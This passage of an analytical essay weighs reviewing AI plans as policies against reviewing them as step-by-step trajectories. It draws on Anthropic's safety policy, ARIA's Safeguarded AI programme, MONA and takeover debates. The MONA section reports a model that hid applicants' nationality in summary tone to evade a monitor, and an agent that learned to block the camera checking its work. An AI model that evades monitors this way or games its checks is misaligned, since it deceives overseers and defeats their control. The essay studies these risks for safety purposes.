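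Anthropic records these changes openly, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the revised thresholds near the start. Its policy is better than the adaptive plans that American judges have criticised agencies for, which had no thresholds at all. But for future models the policy calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low instead of listing the required safeguards, which gives a reviewer less to check.

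### Who can stop the company

Anthropic's staff assess the risks, and the chief executive and another company official decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review, and the reviewers have needed its approval. This is an improvement, but the trust still can't veto policy changes under these rules.

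Anthropic also sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one in October, nearly three months early. The goal was to find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Publishing such goals makes failures easier to notice, but no one outside the company has to confirm that it met them.

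The fourth question has the least satisfactory answer. When a test gives an ambiguous result, or a model poses a danger that the policy doesn't mention, Anthropic's leaders have to use their judgement. Since April the policy has stated that they may pause even when no rule requires it.

They have since used that discretion. Amodei (2026) announced a delay in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is substantial, and the company was evidently willing to accept some competitive disadvantage. But because no published trigger required the delay,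 outsiders couldn't have predicted it and can't count on another.

Amodei also called for a law requiring government agencies or licensed outsiders to test advanced models. Under this law, regulators could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. A developer then couldn't escape a safeguard just by rewriting its own policy.

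## Should reviewers of AI plans judge policies instead of trajectories?

Even a regulator with the power to stop an AI system has to decide what to examine before approving its plan. The argument for examining the policy has six premises:

1. Nobody can forecast the later course of an open-ended plan.
2. An agent that replans will leave the approved path anyway.
3. Feedback can keep outcomes within bounds when nobody can predict the path.
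4. Reviewers can tell a good policy from a bad one.
5. Monitoring is truthful, and someone can act on it in time.
6. People can repair the errors that remain.

Bad forecasts and unplanned departures from a trajectory are reasons to distrust it, but they don't show that a policy is better. A reviewer can conclude that only if the policy's outcomes are bounded, people can judge the policy, monitoring is honest, and errors can be repaired.

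### Predicting the plan and keeping to it

The claim about forecasts holds for only some plans. Errors make a long forecast useless if they grow, but do limited harm if they fade by themselves. A ten-year plan may also include a few large steps, such as building a dam, that will happen roughly as written if they happen at all.

An agent doesn't have to leave the approved path either, because its designers can make it stop and ask. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of needing a change. A 50-step plan then has only an 8% chance of needing no changes, but the agent asks just 2.5 times on average, which is manageable. A 2,000-step plan would produce about 100 requests. In Anthropic's coding study, people who had seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. The premise about departures is therefore much stronger for long jobs than for short ones.

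### Can feedback bound the outcome?

In this version of the earlier example, where a gap grows unless somebody corrects it, nobody knows the growth rate. The reviewer knows only that the gap changes by between −10% and +50% a step by itself, and that no shock is larger than 0.3. A fixed plan that starts on target could miss by 34 after ten steps. The policy u = −1.2x leaves at most 30% of any gap after each step, before any new shock, so from the same start the gap never exceeds 0.3 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43.

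This supports the premise well, but the bound covers only the quantity x measures. For example, a policy that keeps a river's flow within limits might still kill its fish.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to provide such bounds for AI systems. They propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The proof is normally about a policy. ARIA's *Funded projects*, which lists research on this approach, describes certificates showing that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification.

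The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write adequate models by hand for some aircraft and cars, but perhaps not for the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, where a machine might have to learn the model. Because people are also hard to predict, they suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them.

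Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the proof can allow for the model's unreliability, in answer to the possible objection that the world is too chaotic for any such model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% a step, the guarantee is about 90% for ten steps but only 37% for a hundred, so even a flawless proof can give little assurance about a long programme.

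They also reply that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then people can build world models that are accurate enough. This doesn't quite follow. The policy u = −1.2x works for a wide range of growth rates, so its success isn't evidence that anyone knows the true rate. A capable agent might likewise succeed by correcting its mistakes in a world that neither it nor its reviewers could predict. Their remaining reply, which is more convincing, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

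Self-driving cars can add run-time assurance, in which a backup system takes over if the model's assumptions stop holding. The backup system maintains a smaller set of safety requirements.

### The state of the programme in 2026

David "davidad" Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" to manage physical systems. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes a formal world model and safety specifications, and machine-learning components that propose policies for each task.

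In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had expected to choose none of the applicants, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary capabilities. Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

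The agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. First-round projects will continue to their planned end. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failed test of the method. But the changes postpone the evidence a river manager would need, because a proof that a firewall is secure doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate model of a wetland.

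Ammann also expects that as machines produce and check more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those carefully.

### Can reviewers recognise a good policy?

A reviewer may not notice what a specification leaves out. Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to power his house. It works, and he publishes the design without asking whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Someone could, and testing the generator as a source of power would not have revealed this.

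A second AI system could warn the reviewer, but the reviewer would need to know whether to believe it. Wentworth compares the reviewer to a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder. If one adviser says a strange powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, the lord can't tell who is right by listening to them argue.

Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among many systems, in what he calls an *open agency*. Some systems propose plans, and independent critics help select among them. Others carry out small steps within budgets and deadlines, while independent monitoring guides revisions. The reviewer still sees written plans but gets repeated chances to change them, so this is closer to frequent trajectory review than to approving a policy once. The proposal overlaps with Safeguarded AI, which davidad still considers an open agency architecture, as he notes in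 *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* questioned how much reviewers contribute by selecting among proposals. The reader reasoned that choosing one plan from 1,024 conveys only 10 bits about what the reviewer wants, while a plan may contain many thousands. Reviewing the same number of plans in 512 pairs, with revisions after each choice, could convey up to 512 bits. This is a good argument for revising plans instead of just selecting them. However, the number of bits doesn't measure how important a choice is, since a veto conveys only one bit but can prevent a disaster.

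Another reader points out that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift in a direction nobody wants. Consulting more critics would also do little to help the medieval lord if they all shared a blind spot.

### Training a planner that reviewers can follow

Developers could instead train AI systems to use only strategies that reviewers understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step can earn credit for rewards that arrive much later, so an agent can learn a long strategy that nobody else understands. Under MONA, the agent is trained to maximise

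immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness

Later rewards don't count towards an earlier step, so training gives the agent no incentive to prepare a trick several steps ahead unless the overseer independently thinks the preparation is a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for references to nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the model performed about as well as possible without using nationality,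 and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

MONA's overseers only have to judge whether a step is likely to help, which is easier than predicting everything that follows. MONA can therefore rely on their foresight even if nobody can forecast an open-ended plan. In a small grid game, Farquhar and colleagues found that even very noisy judgements could produce good behaviour, provided the agent could optimise a suitable number of steps ahead. If it optimised too far ahead, it learned to block the camera that was supposed to check its work.

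A more serious conflict with adaptive management is that Farquhar and colleagues want overseers to approve steps that seem good, without using the agent's actual results. They want this because the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary when, in another version of the loan experiment, they based approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made from that summary. Adaptive managers could still use the results to improve their own understanding of a river, but an AI planner rewarded for those results might learn to influence the measurements instead.

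MONA may also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, once played a move that top players at first took for a mistake. MONA can't prevent harm from a single bad step that the overseer approves, so each step must be too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the risks are still limited enough that closer monitoring is the better choice.

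### Seeing a mistake and undoing it

Monitoring becomes less reliable when somebody gains from better readings. Wentworth describes a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They respond by writing software that fails silently. He argues that training AI systems on human ratings similarly fixes some problems and hides others.

Even truthful monitoring may be too slow. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people took decades of widespread use to become clear, so a trigger based on that harm would have come too late.

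Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that people will be able to repair the most important error. According to online material for the book, quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers can test and correct an AI system only before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but it has to keep behaving well afterwards. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin*, where he described failure on the first really dangerous attempt as fatal.

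Others expect gradual correction to work better than this. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has compared training to breeding animals. He thinks that if people were bred for friendliness, with the friendliest and most capable supervising each generation, the process might keep working until their abilities were far beyond today's human level. The comparison makes a gradual transition easier to imagine, but it assumes that the supervisors can recognise real friendliness.

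A commenter on Wentworth's post objects to dividing possible futures into those where iteration works and those where it fails, because correction may work to some degree and better techniques may make it work well enough for survival. Wentworth replies that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, and puts the probability that relying on iteration fails for advanced AI close to 1. His examples show ways iteration can fail, but they don't justify that much confidence.

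*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* likewise accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for a probability above 98%. A review in Lawfare, a website on law and security, says his book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

A failed takeover by a weaker system might give people a warning. One participant in the discussion of the non-review suggests that a system might try with only a 10% chance of success because it expects more powerful rivals. But they argue that a system with a 95% chance would still put people in a new situation. The warning would help only if people used it to stop or change what they were building.

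Drexler expects people to keep developing and directing many systems with limited tasks, so no single choice of goals has to be final. A reader replies that a generally intelligent open agency might also give people only one chance.

Most reviewers can judge a plan for a river or a database without settling this dispute, but it affects which steps they should regard as repairable. Giving an AI system control over its own monitoring could be impossible to undo, even if the agreement granting that control has a cancellation clause.

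### The costs of each kind of review

Moving from trajectories to policies has five main costs:

- The reviewer has to test behaviour across many possible histories, which takes more skill and computing than reading a list.
- Someone must pay for monitoring as long as the policy is in force, and for people who can respond to what it reveals.
- The planner gains discretion. If the reviewer approves any dam release between 20 and 80 cubic metres per second, the planner may choose 80 on a day when the reviewer would have preferred 20.
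- Responsibility becomes harder to assign. If fish die in year 6, the planner can say it followed the rule, the reviewer can say the rule passed its tests, and the agency can blame the data.
- The public may have no final decision to contest, because the important choices arise gradually from a rule approved years earlier.

A contract can reduce some of these drawbacks by naming who is responsible for the rule, the measurements and the response to an alarm, and by requiring public reviews at fixed dates. But Ammann still lists maintaining accountability and giving people ways to contest decisions among her programme's open problems.

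Reviewers who stay with trajectories have other costs:

- They give approval to steps that may never happen, while the steps the planner takes instead receive no review.
- If they require the planner to follow the list, it can't respond to new information. If they require fresh approval for each change, they create delays and become less attentive.
- They may reject good plans because they count every possible mistake and ignore the planner's ability to recover.
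- They give planners a reason to write vague steps, such as "manage flows appropriately", so that nothing counts as a departure.

The drawbacks of trajectory review are small for a short task with few surprises. They can be very large for a ten-year programme, but so can the harm from trusting a policy with an irreversible action.

### A ten-year programme for a river basin

In an invented example, a river basin has a dam, farms and a wetland, and an imported weed is spreading along the river. An AI system proposes to buy water from farmers, clear the weed with machines, and release a flood from the dam every spring so that a native fish can spawn. In year 4, it would also release a foreign beetle that eats the weed. Once the beetles spread, nobody can remove them.

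| | Trajectory review | Policy review | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer requests | Dates, volumes, costs and expected results for every step | Rules for each action, tests in simulated droughts, and a monitoring plan | Tested rules for floods, water purchases and clearing, and an exact plan for the beetle |
| What the reviewer is likely to catch | The irreversible release | A flood rule that fails in a long drought | Both problems |
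| What the reviewer may miss | How the planner will change the floods in dry years | Harm from the beetle that the simulations omit or average away | Irreversible harm that nobody has recognised |

The trajectory includes ten spring floods but doesn't show that the planner will skip the flood in a dry year to save water for the farms. The fish lives for about three years, so three springs in a row without a flood would eliminate it from the river. If one year in four is dry and the years are independent, the chance of three dry years in a row during the decade is about 10%. Droughts often last several years, which would make the risk higher.

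A policy reviewer who simulates many droughts would find this problem. The reviewer could then forbid a third skipped flood in a row and require the dam to keep enough water in reserve. The reserve would leave farmers with less water, so they should have a chance to challenge the requirement before the first drought.

The beetle is harder to assess this way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it eats only the weed, which would be worth £2 million a year. Otherwise it also destroys plants that the wetland needs, for a net loss of £8 million a year. Over years 4 to 10, the average gain is

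7 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8) = £7 million

A reviewer who ranks policies by their average result over the programme would favour the release. That average gives no special weight to losing the wetland, and it omits damage after year 10. If every simulated beetle eats only the weed, the reviewer won't see any danger. Monitoring might later detect the harm, but nobody could reverse it.

Under the mixed rule, the reviewer approves policies for reversible actions and paths for irreversible ones. The planner can adjust the floods, water purchases and clearing within tested limits. The beetle release needs separate approval shortly beforehand, covering a stated species, number, place and date. The approval lapses if any of these changes or if new evidence suggests more danger.

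The reviewer could require trials in enclosed ponds during years 2 and 3. Suppose they cost £1 million, detect 90% of harmful beetles and never reject a harmless one. The average gain becomes

7 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.01 × 8) − 1 = about £11 million

The probability of releasing a harmful beetle falls from 10% to 1%, and the release still happens on time if the trials find no harm. Real trials would be less reliable than this if they left out plants the beetle would encounter in the wild.

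A policy could include the same trials and automatic release of the beetle after a good result. The separate approval also lets people consider evidence that the original rule didn't anticipate, such as a report of damage in another country. It also makes someone responsible for a specific decision that opponents can challenge before the release.

However, the planner could make the release difficult to refuse. If it expects a beetle release in year 4, it may spend less on clearing the weed in years 1 to 3. Each spending cut looks reversible, but by year 4 the weed may have spread too far for machines to control. The reviewer should therefore require the policy to keep a workable alternative until the release decision.

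MONA could help with these earlier cuts, because its training gives the planner no incentive to weaken the alternative for a later reward. It would protect much less against the release itself, which is a single step that a planner might persuade an overseer to approve.

The mixed rule also requires someone to decide which actions are irreversible. The planner shouldn't have the final say, because it may favor calling an action reversible to keep more freedom to act. A sensible default would be to require separate approval unless the planner can show how people would notice the damage and repair it in time. An office agent, for example, might need approval to delete the only copy of a file, publish private data or make a payment the bank can't recall.

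Reviewers need to apply this test to the whole sequence of actions as well as to each action, and the policy needs to limit both. The dam's operators can always release a flood next spring, so skipping this year's looks reversible, but the third skipped flood eliminates the fish. If almost every action turns out to need separate approval, the mixed rule becomes trajectory review again, with the same delays and loss of attention.

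Refusing to release the beetle may also be irreversible. If the weed would destroy the wetland's native plants by year 6, a reviewer who waits for perfect evidence could lose the wetland they want to protect. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Here, the reviewer would have to compare the risk of releasing the beetle with the risk of leaving the weed, and ask for a plan with dates in either case.
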